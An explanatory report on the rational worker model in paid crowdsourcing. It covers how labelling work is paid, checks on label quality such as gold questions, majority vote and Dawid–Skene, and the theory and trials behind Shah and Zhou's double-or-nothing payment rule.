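# The rational worker model in crowdsourcing: expected payment and the quality of labels

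## How labels are bought and how their quality is judged

The rational worker model in crowdsourcing is the assumption that people who label data for money give whatever answers bring them the highest expected payment. Crowdsourcing means splitting a large job into small questions and offering them online to many people. The labels matter because many machine-learning systems learn from labelled examples, such as photographs that somebody has marked "bridge" or "not a bridge". Researchers use the assumption to design ways of paying for labels, and buyers rely on it, often without noticing, when they decide how far to trust the labels they have bought.

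### One job, from posting to payment

Suppose a mapping company wants to know which of its 10,000 street photographs show a bridge. A requester, here the mapping company, posts the questions and pays workers to answer them. Requesters and workers could meet on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that opened in 2005. A task there often paid only a few cents, according to TechRepublic's *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years*, and Amazon put the number of workers at more than 500,000. The site closed for good on 30 September 2026, according to Amazon's *Mechanical Turk is no longer available* (2026). Its procedure still matters because researchers ran many of their experiments on paid workers there.

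Amazon advised requesters to divide their work into tasks small enough to finish in a web browser. In its example, which resembles the mapping company's job, a project to sort 10,000 images became 10,000 separate tasks, with hundreds of workers busy at the same time. A requester could also ask several workers the same question and compare their answers, or bundle several questions into one task. Suppose the mapping company makes 200 batches of 50 photographs and asks three workers to label each batch.

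*Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (Ho, Suri and colleagues, 2015) describes how workers were paid on the site. A worker saw a description of the task and its base payment, a fixed sum for completing it. She accepted the task, did the work and submitted it for the requester to approve or reject. She received the base payment if the requester approved her work and nothing if the requester rejected it. The requester could add a bonus to the base payment, whether or not the description had mentioned one. If the requester neither approved nor rejected the work within 30 days, the site approved it automatically.

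Each acceptance or rejection also affected the worker's approval rating, the fraction of her submitted tasks that requesters had accepted. Requesters could restrict a task to workers with a good record. CloudResearch's *Rejecting Workers* warned requesters that a worker whose task was rejected could therefore lose future work as well as the pay for that task.

Most requesters did not say how bad a submission had to be before they would reject it, and workers seem to have guessed. Ho and colleagues asked 1,000 workers to find 20 typing errors in an article. They promised some workers the base payment for finding a single error and made no such promise to the others. Among workers who were not offered a bonus, those with the promise found 1.5 fewer errors on average. Ho and colleagues allow that there are other possible explanations, but the most likely is that workers without the promise were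 trying to meet a standard they had imagined. If so, even a "fixed" payment on Mechanical Turk was partly a payment for quality.

Prolific, which is still in operation, follows much the same procedure but gives workers more protection. Approval becomes automatic after 21 days, according to Prolific's *Submissions guide*, and a worker's acceptance rate helps determine which studies she sees. A researcher can ask her to "return" a submission, in which case she loses the reward but avoids a rejection. Prolific removes workers who receive too many rejections. It also sets a default limit on how many rejections a researcher may issue per study, because each one lowers a worker's score, according to *How do I reject or return a submission*.

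The mapping company still has to choose its payment rule, the published function that determines a worker's pay from their answers. It might pay $1.20 for a batch, plus a 60-cent bonus if the work passes a test. But the company is buying 30,000 labels because it does not know the answers, so it is hard to find something to test the work against.

### Judging labels when the answers are unknown

The company wants to know each worker's accuracy, the probability that a label of hers is right. It can't observe this directly, so it uses indirect evidence to estimate how often the labels are right. This estimate is called inferred label quality.

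**Gold questions** are questions whose answers the requester already knows, mixed in with the others unmarked. The company adds ten to each batch, making 60 photographs, and pays the bonus to anyone who gets at least nine of the ten right. One in six of the answers it buys now gives it no new label. The test works well for telling a worker who flips a coin, who passes about 1% of the time, from a worker with 95% accuracy, who passes about 91% of the time. But a mediocre worker with 80% accuracy still passes about 38% of the time. More gold questions would make the test more accurate but cost the company more.

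The choice of gold questions matters as much as their number. Suppose one street photograph in ten shows a bridge, and the company picks its gold questions in the same proportion. A worker who marks everything "not a bridge" without looking then gets nine out of ten and collects the bonus. With five bridges and five other scenes, she would get only five right and miss it. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) derives two further requirements. The answer to a gold question should be highly certain, and the question should look like the ordinary ones. A worker who can spot the gold questions can be careful on those alone, which makes her score on them a poor measure of her work on the other 50 photographs.

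**Majority vote** needs no known answers. The company takes the label that most of the workers gave. If each of three workers is right with probability p, and they err independently of one another, the majority is right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p), which covers the case where all three are right and the case where exactly two are. The same reasoning extends to any odd number of votes, and gives these figures:

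| Accuracy of each worker | Majority of 3 is right | Majority of 5 is right |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97.2% | 99.1% |
| 80% | 89.6% | 94.2% |
| 60% | 64.8% | 68.3% |
| 40% | 35.2% | 31.7% |

Extra votes help a lot when workers are good, help little when they are poor, and do harm when they are less accurate than a coin flip. This assumes that the workers' errors are independent. All three workers may mislabel a viaduct half hidden in fog for the same reason, and their agreement is then no stronger evidence than a single label.

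Majority vote is the most common way of combining labels, and Purificato, Bucarelli and colleagues (2025) studied when it is also the best in *The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift*. They compared it with an ideal method that knows the workers' error rates and the share of questions for which each answer is correct. When questions have two possible answers and workers are equally accurate, better than chance, and as likely to err on one answer as on the other, majority vote matches the ideal method if and only if both shares exceed the workers' error rate.

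The bridge job can easily fail that condition. Suppose one photograph in ten shows a bridge and workers err 20% of the time. Out of 1,000 photographs, about 38 of the 100 that show bridges will get two votes for "bridge" and one against. About 86 of the other 900 will get the same split, because there are so many more of them. A two-to-one vote for "bridge" is therefore wrong more than two-thirds of the time.

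**Estimating each worker's accuracy from agreement** is the more ambitious approach. The standard method goes back to a 1979 paper by Dawid and Skene. In outline, it starts from provisional answers, such as the majority's. It then counts how often each worker matches them, separately for the apparent bridges and for the rest, and recalculates the answers, giving more weight to workers who matched more often. It repeats both steps until the numbers settle. A worker who marks everything "not a bridge" ends up with almost no influence, because her vote is the same whatever the photograph shows.

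Nearly half a century later, the Dawid–Skene method is still used as a baseline. *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (2026) compares new techniques with it, as well as with majority vote and a vote weighted by agreement. In the simulations of *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026), with three, five or seven votes per item, the Dawid–Skene method recovered six to seven percentage points more of the true labels than majority vote. The advantage shrank to 3.0 to 3.5 points when no simulated worker was hostile, and grew to 8.7 to 10.8 points when workers missed true cases more often than they raised false alarms.

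Those simulated workers voted independently, each with an individual accuracy, as the method assumes. Real workers may tire, copy answers, or stop looking at the items. Because the method estimates accuracy only from agreement, it will rate workers who agree without looking as experts.

### Where the work is done now

Amazon gave no reason for closing Mechanical Turk, but TechRepublic connects the closure with AI systems that now do some of the simple tasks people once did there. Much of the paid work has moved to judging the output of language models. Workers typically produce preference labels by reading a request and two candidate answers, then marking the better one. Developers then train the model towards the kind of answer people prefer. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says in a September 2026 system card that it engages workers through data work platforms for preference selection,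 safety evaluation and adversarial testing (trying to provoke a model into bad behaviour).

Many of these workers are professionals. Mercor, which recruits them for AI developers, says about 30,000 work on its platform each week, according to 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese feature article. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reported that recruiters were offering a civil rights attorney $400 an hour in October 2026. That rate is at the top of a wide range. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* counted 3,988 open roles with a stated hourly rate on 4 December 2026. For roles open to US residents in law, medicine and finance, the best-paying platform advertised $300 an hour and the worst-paying $24.

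Workers on an hourly rate are paid for their time regardless of their answers, so requesters have to control quality in other ways, presumably by checking the work and offering the prospect of more. The feature in 凤凰网 follows a former journalist who had to install monitoring software before she could start at Mercor. Other workers reviewed her output, and Mercor cancelled her first project within days. Sacra's *Mercor versus Scale and Surge* estimates that Surge AI, a competitor, has about 50,000 contractors. Surge AI still lets its customers use two older checks, accuracy on gold questions and agreement between workers.

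Agreement between workers and gold questions are both weaker checks for preferences than for bridges. Liu and colleagues point out that a preference usually has no clearly correct label, since careful people differ. Suppose 70% of careful readers would prefer the first of two answers. Two careful workers will then agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), while two workers who flip coins will agree 50% of the time. A requester would need many comparisons to tell those pairs apart. Liu and colleagues therefore insist on gold questions with highly certain answers, but most preference questions don't have such answers.

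### Four terms for a worker's choice

This report has so far treated the worker's accuracy as fixed. In the rational worker model, accuracy is partly the worker's own decision, which the theory describes in four terms.

The *expected value* of an uncertain outcome is the average of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. A worker who gives herself a 70% chance of earning the mapping company's 60-cent bonus has an expected payment of $1.20 + 0.7 × $0.60 = $1.62, although she will receive either $1.20 or $1.80.

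A worker's *best response* is the choice with the highest expected value for her, given the payment rule and what everyone else does. Suppose she would be 95% accurate if she worked carefully and 50% accurate if she clicked carelessly. Careful work then raises her chance of the bonus from about 1% to about 91%, which adds 54 cents to her expected pay. If she values the extra time and trouble at 30 cents, careful work is her best response. If she values them at 80 cents and expects approval either way, her best response is to click carelessly.

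An *equilibrium* is a pattern of behaviour in which nobody can gain by changing only their own choice. The idea is useful when one worker's pay depends on another's answers. Suppose the company paid two cents for every photograph on which a worker's answer matched that of a randomly chosen colleague. Careful labelling by everyone would be an equilibrium, provided that the pay from extra matches outweighed each worker's extra effort. But everyone marking every photograph "not a bridge" would also be an equilibrium, because all the answers would match and a lone honest worker would lose two cents each time she reported a bridge.

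A payment rule is *incentive-compatible* if the behaviour the requester wants is also the worker's best choice. The 60-cent bonus is incentive-compatible for the worker whose care costs 30 cents, but not for the one whose care costs 80 cents. A flat $1.20 with certain approval is not incentive-compatible for any worker who finds care a burden. Liu and colleagues include the same condition in their model of a company hiring a labeller. The company announces a base payment and a bonus, and the labeller then picks the level of commitment that suits her best. The model also requires the offer to be better for her than anything else she could do with her time.

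The condition has a stronger and a weaker form. In the stronger form, honest work is a worker's best choice whatever the other workers do. A bonus for gold questions can meet this form because the answer key doesn't depend on how the others behave. In the weaker form, honest work is her best choice only if the others work honestly too. The two-cent matching rule can meet only the weaker form.

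## What the assumption says and where it comes from

A worker's best response depends on her aim, which researchers have described in four ways. The term "the rational worker" is used for all four, but they can predict different behaviour from the same person on the same job.

### Four versions of the assumption

The simplest version counts nothing but money. The worker gives the answers that maximise

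E[payment]

where E stands for the expected value, worked out with the worker's own probabilities. Shah and Zhou (2014), in *Double or Nothing*, use this version. They start from her confidence in each question, which is the probability she gives to her own best answer being right. They then average over the two things she doesn't know: which of her answers are right, and which of the questions are gold.

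Suppose a worker labels three photographs. Two of them are gold questions, and she earns 60 cents if she gets both right. She is 90%, 80% and 60% confident in her answers. The gold questions could be any of the three pairs, which give her a 72%, 54% or 48% chance of getting both right. The average is 58%, so her expected payment is 34.8 cents. If she switched to the answer she thinks less likely on the third photograph, her expected payment would fall to 28 cents.

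This calculation multiplies her confidences, which is correct only if her mistakes on different photographs are independent. Shah and Zhou assume that they are, and so does *Approval Voting and Incentives in Crowdsourcing* (2015), which applies the same model to questions where a worker may tick several answers.

The next version subtracts the worker's trouble:

E[payment] − effort cost

If the mapping company pays a flat $1.20 whatever the worker answers, every set of answers has the same expected payment, so the money-only version predicts neither careful nor careless work. The version that subtracts the cost of effort predicts careless clicking.

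Cavallo and Jain (2012), in *Efficient Crowdsourcing Contests*, assume producers have this aim in their model of contests for work such as logo design. Horton and Chilton (2010), in *The Labor Economics of Paid Crowdsourcing*, use it to predict how many tasks a worker will do. Their worker maximises P(y) − C(y), where P(y) is the total pay for y tasks and C(y) is the value of the time they take. She works until the next task pays only what her time is worth. If every task pays the same and takes equally long, she never reaches that point, so she does either no tasks or as many as the requester allows. For example, a batch that takes six minutes and pays $1.20 brings in $12 an hour. A worker who values her time at $10 an hour should take every batch she can get, while one who values it at $15 should take none.

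A further version allows for workers who dislike risk:

E[U(payment)]

U is a utility function, which gives the value the worker places on an amount of money. For a risk-neutral worker, who cares only about the average payment, U is a straight line. If U flattens out as payments grow, the worker will accept a lower average payment in exchange for certainty. For example, a payment of 80 cents with probability 0.729, and otherwise nothing, averages 58.3 cents, but a worker whose utility is the square root of the payment would value it the same as a guaranteed 42.5 cents. Shah and Zhou extend their results to utility functions of this kind, if the requester knows the function. A researcher can also subtract effort cost, as long as it is in the same units as U.

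The last version is for payment rules that make one worker's pay depend on what others report. Each worker i maximises

E[payment to i, given what the others do] − effort cost of i

and the prediction is an equilibrium. There may be more than one, as under the two-cent matching rule, so a requester who relies on this version needs some further reason to expect the good one.

### Where the versions came from

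Every part of this model is older than paid online labelling. The money-only version comes from an attempt to score weather forecasters fairly. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) complained that forecasters could "hedge" or "play the system" by forecasting whatever would score best instead of what they expected. He proposed a score that adds up the squared differences between the stated probabilities and what happened, counting 1 for the outcome that occurred and 0 for the other. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst scores 2.

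Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of rain is p and announces r. Her expected score is

2[p(1 − p) + (r − p)²]

which is lowest when r equals p. If she believes in a 70% chance of rain, saying so gives her an expected score of 0.42, while announcing certain rain gives her 0.60. The squaring is essential. With plain gaps in place of squared ones, the honest forecast would have an expected score of 0.84 and the exaggerated one 0.60, so she would gain by exaggerating.

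Brier's forecasters earned no money from their scores, and he assumed only that they wanted good ones. Even so, members of the Weather Bureau section that tried the score criticised it at first. Brier mostly attributed this to their misunderstanding the method or their disappointment at how rarely they could forecast rain with confidence.

Leonard Savage developed the general theory in a 1971 article that appeared just after his death. *個人的確率の抽出に関する1971年のサヴェジ氏の論文の第10節について* (Sono 2006), a Japanese commentary, describes the article as nine sections of mathematics on drawing out a person's probabilities, followed by a tenth on practical matters. A scoring rule is *proper* if someone maximises her expected score by stating her real belief, and *strictly proper* if any other statement lowers that score. There are infinitely many such rules, including Brier's. Shah and Zhou classify their payment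 rule as strictly proper. It scores workers on gold questions, as Brier's rule scores forecasters on the weather.

Carvalho (2015) points out in *Tailored proper scoring rules elicit decision weights* that the theory of scoring rules implicitly assumes people are risk-neutral. Bessler (1989) screened his laboratory subjects for risk neutrality, then had those who passed make forecasts under an improper rule, one that rewards misreporting. Over many periods they behaved much as the theory predicts, although inexperienced subjects could miss the best strategy at first. This is early evidence for the expected-payment model, but Bessler chose these subjects because they fitted one of its premises, and they had time to learn.

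Effort came into the model from economics. In *Moral hazard and observability*, Holmström (1979) studied a principal who hires an agent and sees the result of the work but not the effort behind it. The agent's utility is U(w) − V(a), where w is the pay and V(a) is the burden of effort a. The principal looks for the best contract under two constraints: the agent must expect at least as much utility as she could get elsewhere, and she will choose the effort that gives her the highest expected utility. The model by Liu and colleagues has the same two constraints.

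In one of Holmström's examples, a repairman who makes more effort is likely to keep a machine running longer, but it may still break down early through bad luck. With Holmström's numbers, the best contract gets only half the effort the principal would ask for if she could watch the repairman work. Holmström also proved that any extra information about effort, however imperfect, can make both sides better off. This is a good argument for paying by gold questions. Even a ten-question test that passes 38% of mediocre workers is worth using, at least before counting what the test costs.

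Holmström assumed that the agent dislikes risk, whereas most crowdsourcing models assume a risk-neutral worker. He did so because hidden effort is no obstacle when the agent is risk-neutral. Such an agent could pay the principal a fixed sum and keep whatever the work turned out to be worth, which would give her every reason to do it well. The risk-neutral worker in most crowdsourcing models would therefore seem to remove the problem of hidden effort.

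Labelling sites let requesters pay workers but not fine them, as Shah and Zhou note. Chen, in *The Economics of Crowdsourcing*, works out what follows when the worst a requester can do is refuse to pay. Suppose a batch is worth $3 to a mapping company if it is good and nothing if it is bad, and the worker gets $1.20 only if it is good. She stops taking extra care when another cent of effort adds just one cent to her expected pay, although it would still add 2.5 cents to the expected value of the batch. She therefore puts in less effort than would be best for her and the company together, even though she is risk-neutral.

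Computer scientists came to assume selfish participants in a different way. Nisan and Ronen (1999), in *Algorithmic mechanism design*, observed that the computers on a network belong to different people, who can't be relied on to follow the designer's instructions. The designer should therefore add payments that make following the instructions each owner's best choice. For example, a message might travel by either of two links, which cost their owners 3 cents and 5 cents to run. The system asks for the costs, picks the cheaper link and pays its owner 5 cents, which is what the message would have cost without her link. She gains nothing by exaggerating. If she claims a cost of 4 cents, she still gets 5, and if she claims 6, she loses the job and her 2-cent profit.

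Nisan and Ronen (2001) define a participant's utility as her payment plus the value she puts on the outcome, in the same currency. For a labeller, that value is minus her effort cost, which gives the formula E[payment] − effort cost. Later designers of payment rules also took from Nisan and Ronen the view that self-interest is a fact to design around and that a rule is sound if it works on selfish people. *Millionaire* (2018), which concerns payments to workers who can ask for hints, takes its definition of incentive compatibility from a 2007 book on algorithmic game theory that Nisan co-edited.

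The equilibrium version of the assumption comes from work on product reviews. A scoring rule needs a known outcome, but nobody can look up whether a restaurant is good. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2005) replaces the outcome with another person's report. The system uses one rater's report to forecast the probable report of a second rater, then scores that forecast against the second rater's report. Honest reporting is then an equilibrium. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2002) had already shown, for buyers reporting on sellers, that a designer can increase such payments until they cover the raters' effort. Scoring reports against each other is the idea behind peer prediction, in which a requester without known answers pays workers according to how their reports relate to one another.

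By 2010 the pieces were all available, and Mechanical Turk looked like the ideal place to apply them. Chen remarks that this very new market resembled the simplest textbook model of a labour market. Strangers accepted or declined small offers, with no benefits, unions or careers to consider. Chen adds that even if workers treated it as a game, the object was something like getting the most pennies for the least effort.

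That picture leaves out the approval rating. A worker whose access to future tasks depended on her record did have a career of sorts, which gave her a reason to work carefully beyond any single task's payment rule. Cavallo and Jain concede in a footnote that "irrational" motives may contribute to the success of many crowdsourcing sites. Holmström, who formalised hidden effort in economics, also came to look beyond pay. His Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), describes a shift from models focused narrowly on performance pay to ones in which employees have several tasks and firms also rely on incentives other than money.

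### Two defences of treating money as linear

Many crowdsourcing models leave out U, even though people often dislike risk. Shah and Zhou justify this by arguing that luck averages out over many tasks. A task takes a few minutes and pays a few tens of cents, and workers typically do tens to hundreds of tasks a day, so their hourly earnings soon settle close to the expected value.

The 80-cent payment described above is a fair test of this argument. Under Shah and Zhou's double-or-nothing rule, a worker who answers three gold questions with 90% confidence in each has a 0.9³ = 0.729 chance of earning the 80 cents, and otherwise earns nothing. Her mean pay is 58.3 cents, with a standard deviation of 35.6 cents, or 61% of the mean. The standard error of her average pay is 19% of the mean over 10 such tasks and 6% over 100.

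The argument is therefore sound for a worker who does a hundred tasks in a day but rather weak for one who does ten. With ten tasks, she expects $5.83 but will earn $4.00 or less about one time in ten. Averaging also works only if her results on different tasks are independent. If a series of photographs is foggy, or she has misunderstood what counts as a bridge, her failures will cluster. A correlation of 0.1 between the results of any two tasks would raise the standard error over 100 tasks from 6% to 20%, and even thousands more tasks would barely reduce it.

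Horton and Chilton instead argue that the payments are so small that an extra cent is worth as much to the worker at the end of the job as at the beginning. They therefore set u(w) = w, meaning that the utility of a sum of money is the sum itself.

The arithmetic supports them, provided that the worker sees the payment as an addition to what she already has. Suppose she has $500 and each doubling of her wealth is worth the same to her, which implies a fairly strong dislike of risk. To swap the 80-cent gamble for a guaranteed payment, she would give up only about a hundredth of a cent of its average value. But if she judges the payment on its own, with the square-root utility used earlier, she would give up 15.8 cents, over a thousand times as much. The defence therefore depends on how she views the payment, which its small size alone doesn't determine. Horton and Chilton's own experiments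 give some reason for doubt, since a number of their workers seemed to aim for particular totals.

Small stakes also create a problem elsewhere in the model. If 58 cents is too little to change the value of money to a worker, it may also be too little to make the payment rule worth studying carefully. A worker who values her time at $6 an hour loses 10 cents for every minute she spends on the instructions. Shah and Zhou acknowledge, in describing their own experiments, that workers who meet a rule for a handful of tasks and at most a few dollars can't be expected to understand it completely or act exactly as it requires. They expect incentive compatibility to matter when a rule stays in use for longer or more money is involved. But larger sums weaken the small-stakes defence. It was never meant for the lawyers and doctors who now judge the output of language models at up to hundreds of dollars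 an hour, and for whom losing a project is a serious loss.

### The premises behind the prediction

Both defences concern a single premise, that money counts linearly. A requester who uses the model to judge labels needs four others as well, because she is reasoning along a chain:

payment rule → worker's behaviour → labels → inferred label quality

The mapping company might reason as follows. The 60-cent bonus makes care worth 54 cents to a worker, and care costs her 30 cents, so she will be careful. Careful workers are 95% accurate, and three of them label each photograph, so the majority will be right 99.3% of the time. Each step needs at least one premise about the worker.

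| Premise | Where it enters the chain | One way it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Only this payment matters to her | From payment rule to behaviour | She is protecting her approval rating |
| Money counts linearly | From payment rule to behaviour | She prefers a smaller, safer payment |
| She knows her confidence | From payment rule to behaviour, and from behaviour to labels | She is surer than she should be |
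| She understands and believes the rule | From payment rule to behaviour | She expects the requester to find an excuse not to pay |
| She does the work herself and independently | From behaviour to labels, and from labels to inferred quality | She copies an answer from someone else |

The requester can benefit when the assumption is false. A worker who cares about her rating or takes pride in the job may label carefully for a flat fee, even though the model predicts careless clicking.

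The premise about confidence is that the worker can put a number on how sure she is, and that this number matches her actual accuracy. Shah and Zhou call the first claim a mathematical idealisation, which is one reason they ask workers only to skip a question or pick from a few levels of certainty. The second claim fails when a worker is overconfident. If she is 90% confident on each of three gold questions but only 80% accurate, she expects 58 cents from the double-or-nothing rule and will average 41 cents. Doing more tasks will not close that gap, because averaging evens out luck but does not correct her overconfidence.

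Shah and Zhou tested their approach with imperfect confidence, in simulations that scattered workers' true accuracy around their stated confidence with a standard deviation of ten percentage points. Letting workers skip questions helped about as much as before. But these errors go in both directions and partly cancel. The test would be harder if nearly all workers were overconfident, because they would answer many questions that the requester wanted them to skip.

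A worker may understand how a bonus is calculated and still doubt that the requester will pay it, particularly on a site where requesters can reject work without saying what standard they apply. If she thinks she has only a 50% chance of receiving a bonus she has earned, careful work raises her expected payment by 27 cents instead of 54, which is not enough to justify 30 cents' worth of effort.

The premise of independent work matters most at the end of the chain. Suppose all three of the mapping company's workers are 95% accurate but make the same mistakes, perhaps because two of them copy from the third. The majority is then right 95% of the time instead of 99.3%, and out of 10,000 photographs about 500 get the wrong label when the company expects about 70. The company could not detect this from the workers' individual scores on gold questions, because each worker would still get about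 95% right.

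## Payment by questions with known answers

When a requester pays by gold questions, the money-only version of the assumption is enough to predict how a worker will answer.

Under the rational worker model, the most obvious payment rule encourages guessing. Suppose the mapping company pays 5 cents for each right answer to a gold question and nothing for a wrong one. A worker who has no idea whether a foggy photograph shows a bridge should guess, since a guess may earn her 5 cents and a blank earns her nothing. The company can't tell her guesses from the answers she was sure of. Shah and Zhou tried to solve this by adding an "I'm not sure" button and looking for a payment rule that would make using it honestly the worker's best choice.

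### The double-or-nothing rule

The requester first chooses a skip threshold T, the confidence below which she wants workers to skip. Each worker has a small starting bonus, which the requester multiplies once for every gold question:

- by 1/T if the worker's answer is right
- by 1 if she skipped the question
- by 0 if her answer is wrong

If there are G gold questions and the highest possible bonus is μ, the bonus starts at μT^G, and a worker who gets every gold question right earns μ. When T = 1/2, each right answer doubles the bonus and any wrong answer reduces it to zero, hence the name "double or nothing". At this value of T, with three gold questions and a top bonus of 80 cents, the bonus starts at 10 cents.

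Suppose a worker faces three gold questions and is 90%, 70% and 40% confident in her best answers. (The third question must have at least three options, because with only two, her best answer would have a probability of at least 50%.) Answering the first question doubles her bonus with probability 0.9 and reduces it to zero otherwise, so on average it multiplies the bonus by 1.8. The same calculation gives 1.4 for the second question and 0.8 for the third.

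| Questions she answers | Expected bonus |
|---|---|
| None | 10 cents |
| The first | 10 × 1.8 = 18 cents |
| The first and second | 10 × 1.8 × 1.4 = 25.2 cents |
| All three | 10 × 1.8 × 1.4 × 0.8 = 20.2 cents |

She does best by answering the two questions on which her confidence is above 50% and skipping the third.

The general proof follows the same steps. If a worker answers a gold question with confidence p, her bonus is multiplied by 1/T with probability p and by 0 otherwise, so the average multiplier is p/T. If she skips, the multiplier is 1. If her mistakes on different questions are independent, her expected bonus is the starting sum times the product of these averages. Answering therefore raises her expected bonus when p is above the threshold T, lowers it when p is below T, and makes no difference when they are equal. Choosing an answer she thinks less likely would replace p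 with a smaller number, so whenever she answers, she gives her best answer.

In a real task most questions are not gold, and the worker doesn't know which ones are, but her best pattern of answers stays the same. Whichever questions are gold, no other pattern gives her a higher expected bonus, so this one is also best on average.

The right threshold depends on the type of question. On a yes-or-no question a worker's confidence never falls below 50%, so with T = 1/2 she would never have a reason to skip. For a task with photographs of bridges, Shah and Zhou used a multiplier of 1.5, which sets the threshold at two-thirds.

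### Why one mistake costs the whole bonus

Shah and Zhou derive the double-or-nothing rule, under which a single wrong answer loses the whole bonus, from a much milder condition they call *no free lunch*. This condition requires that a worker get no bonus if she attempts at least one gold question and every answer she attempts is wrong. They prove that double-or-nothing is the only incentive-compatible rule that meets the condition, even though the condition seems to rule out very little. Somebody who guesses at three yes-or-no questions, for example, will get all three wrong only one time in eight.

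The argument begins with a worker whose confidence in one question is exactly T. She must be indifferent between answering and skipping, because a little more confidence should make her answer and a little less should make her skip. Shah and Zhou show that this indifference must hold separately for every possible set of results on the other gold questions:

T × (pay if right) + (1 − T) × (pay if wrong) = pay if skipped

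Now suppose she got the first gold question wrong and skipped the third. If she skips the second or gets it wrong too, every answer she gave is wrong, so the no-free-lunch condition makes both payments zero. It then follows from the equation that her payment is zero even if she gets the second question right. The same reasoning extends to more right answers, so after one mistake the bonus is zero however many other questions she gets right. Since "pay if wrong" is zero everywhere, the equation implies that a right answer pays 1/T times as much as a skip. The top bonus then determines the starting sum.

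Shah and Zhou prove that no incentive-compatible rule can pay nothing to every worker who has no right answers, including one who skips everything. If skipping everything paid nothing, a worker who was unsure about every question would guess, because she might earn something. The 10 cents for skipping everything gives her a reason to admit that she doesn't know.

If the requester drops the no-free-lunch condition, the simplest alternative is an additive rule, which divides the top bonus equally among the gold questions. With a top bonus of 80 cents, three gold questions and T = 1/2, it pays 26.7 cents for each right answer, 13.3 cents for each skip and nothing for a wrong answer. A payment maximiser skips at the same threshold as before, because answering is worth p × 26.7 cents and skipping is worth 13.3 cents. But the two rules pay a careless worker very differently. The table gives expected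 bonuses for yes-or-no questions, with the same threshold and top bonus.

| Worker | Double-or-nothing, 3 gold | Additive, 3 gold | Double-or-nothing, 10 gold | Additive, 10 gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses at random | 10 cents | 40 cents | 0.08 cents | 40 cents |
| Skips everything | 10 cents | 40 cents | 0.08 cents | 40 cents |
| 90% confident on each | 58.3 cents | 72 cents | 27.9 cents | 72 cents |
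| Certain of each | 80 cents | 80 cents | 80 cents | 80 cents |

Under the additive rule, a random guesser earns half the top bonus on average, however many gold questions there are, but under double-or-nothing her expected bonus halves with every extra gold question. Shah and Zhou prove that no other incentive-compatible rule with the same top bonus pays a random guesser so little.

Adding gold questions to deter guessers also makes the bonus riskier for good workers. With ten gold questions, a worker who is 90% confident on each will lose her whole bonus about two times in three. A worker who dislikes this risk would skip some questions even when her confidence is above T. *Prospect Theory Based Crowdsourcing for Classification in the Presence of Spammers* (2019) therefore replaces the payment-maximising worker with a different model of how people weigh risks.

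### The trial on Mechanical Turk

Shah and Zhou tried the rule in nine tasks on Mechanical Turk between June and October 2013. In five tasks, workers chose from a list to identify the Golden Gate Bridge, breeds of dog, heads of countries, the continents that flags belonged to, and textures. In the other four, they typed out licence plates, blurry text or short audio clips. Each task had between 10 and 126 questions. Every worker had completed at least 100 earlier tasks, with an approval rate of 95% or more.

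Each task ran under three payment rules, with 35 workers for each combination of task and rule, or 945 worker-tasks. The baseline paid a fixed amount for each correct answer to a gold question and had no skip button. The second rule was double-or-nothing. The third extended it by asking workers how sure they were of each answer. In the bridge task, a right answer marked "absolutely sure" raised the bonus by 50% and a wrong one reduced it to zero. A right answer marked "moderately sure" raised the bonus by 40% and a wrong one halved it. A worker maximising expected payment would skip below 56% confidence, choose "moderately sure" between 56% and 83%, and choose "absolutely sure" above that.

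In the bridge task, a worker who doesn't want to look at the photographs could click at random under the baseline. She would expect 7.5 cents in bonuses, and the requester would get 21 worthless labels. Under double-or-nothing, random clicking would bring her only about 2.5 cents. She would earn the most without looking by pressing "I'm not sure" 21 times, which would bring her 5.9 cents and add no false labels.

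Shah and Zhou found much lower error rates among attempted questions under both new rules than under the baseline. Total spending was similar, and in most tasks slightly lower. When workers stated their confidence, their more confident answers were more often right. Skipping leaves fewer labels, so Shah and Zhou also checked whether the final labels improved. For the five multiple-choice tasks, they repeatedly drew between 3 and 11 workers at random and took a majority vote. In most cases the double-or-nothing labels contained fewer errors than the baseline labels, and in many cases at most half as many.

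This is good evidence that the skip button and double-or-nothing payment together can produce better labels, but much weaker evidence that workers maximised their expected payment. The baseline workers had no skip button, so the trial can't separate the effect of the payment from that of the button. Workers who simply wanted to be honest would also have skipped the questions they found hard, which would also have lowered the error rate among the remaining questions.

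The money also gave workers little reason to find the exact threshold. Suppose a worker in the bridge task was 90% confident on 20 of the photographs and 60% confident on the last. With a threshold of two-thirds, she should skip the last one. Her expected bonus would be 13.98 cents if she skipped it and 13.82 cents if she answered it. The mistake would cost her less than a fifth of a cent, partly because only 3 of the 21 photographs were gold. Shah and Zhou caution that workers who meet a rule briefly and for small sums won't follow it exactly. That caveat seems if anything too mild, since even a worker trying hard to earn as much as possible could have had no practical reason to care where the threshold lay.

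To test the assumption directly, a researcher would have to give workers the same buttons under different payment rules, or measure their confidence separately and check whether they skipped questions when it was below T. A companion experiment ran the first kind of test for a related rule.

### Letting workers tick several answers

*Approval voting* lets a worker tick every answer she thinks could be right. *Approval Voting and Incentives in Crowdsourcing* gives the example of a photograph of a spotted cat. One worker is sure it is a cheetah or a leopard, and another is sure it is a cheetah or a jaguar. If each may choose only one answer, they might choose "leopard" and "jaguar", and the requester learns nothing definite. If each may tick two, "cheetah" is the only answer with two votes.

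To stop workers from ticking everything, the proposed rule cuts the remaining bonus by a fixed share ρ for each extra tick. It removes the whole bonus if a worker leaves the right answer to any gold question unticked. Suppose ρ is 20% and there is one gold question, for which a worker gives "cheetah" a probability of 60%, "leopard" 30% and "jaguar" 10%. Ticking only "cheetah" gives her 60% of the full bonus on average. Adding "leopard" raises this to 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%, but adding "jaguar" too lowers it to 1 × 0.8² = 64%. To maximize her expected bonus, she should therefore tick "cheetah" and "leopard" and leave out "jaguar", although she thinks it possible.

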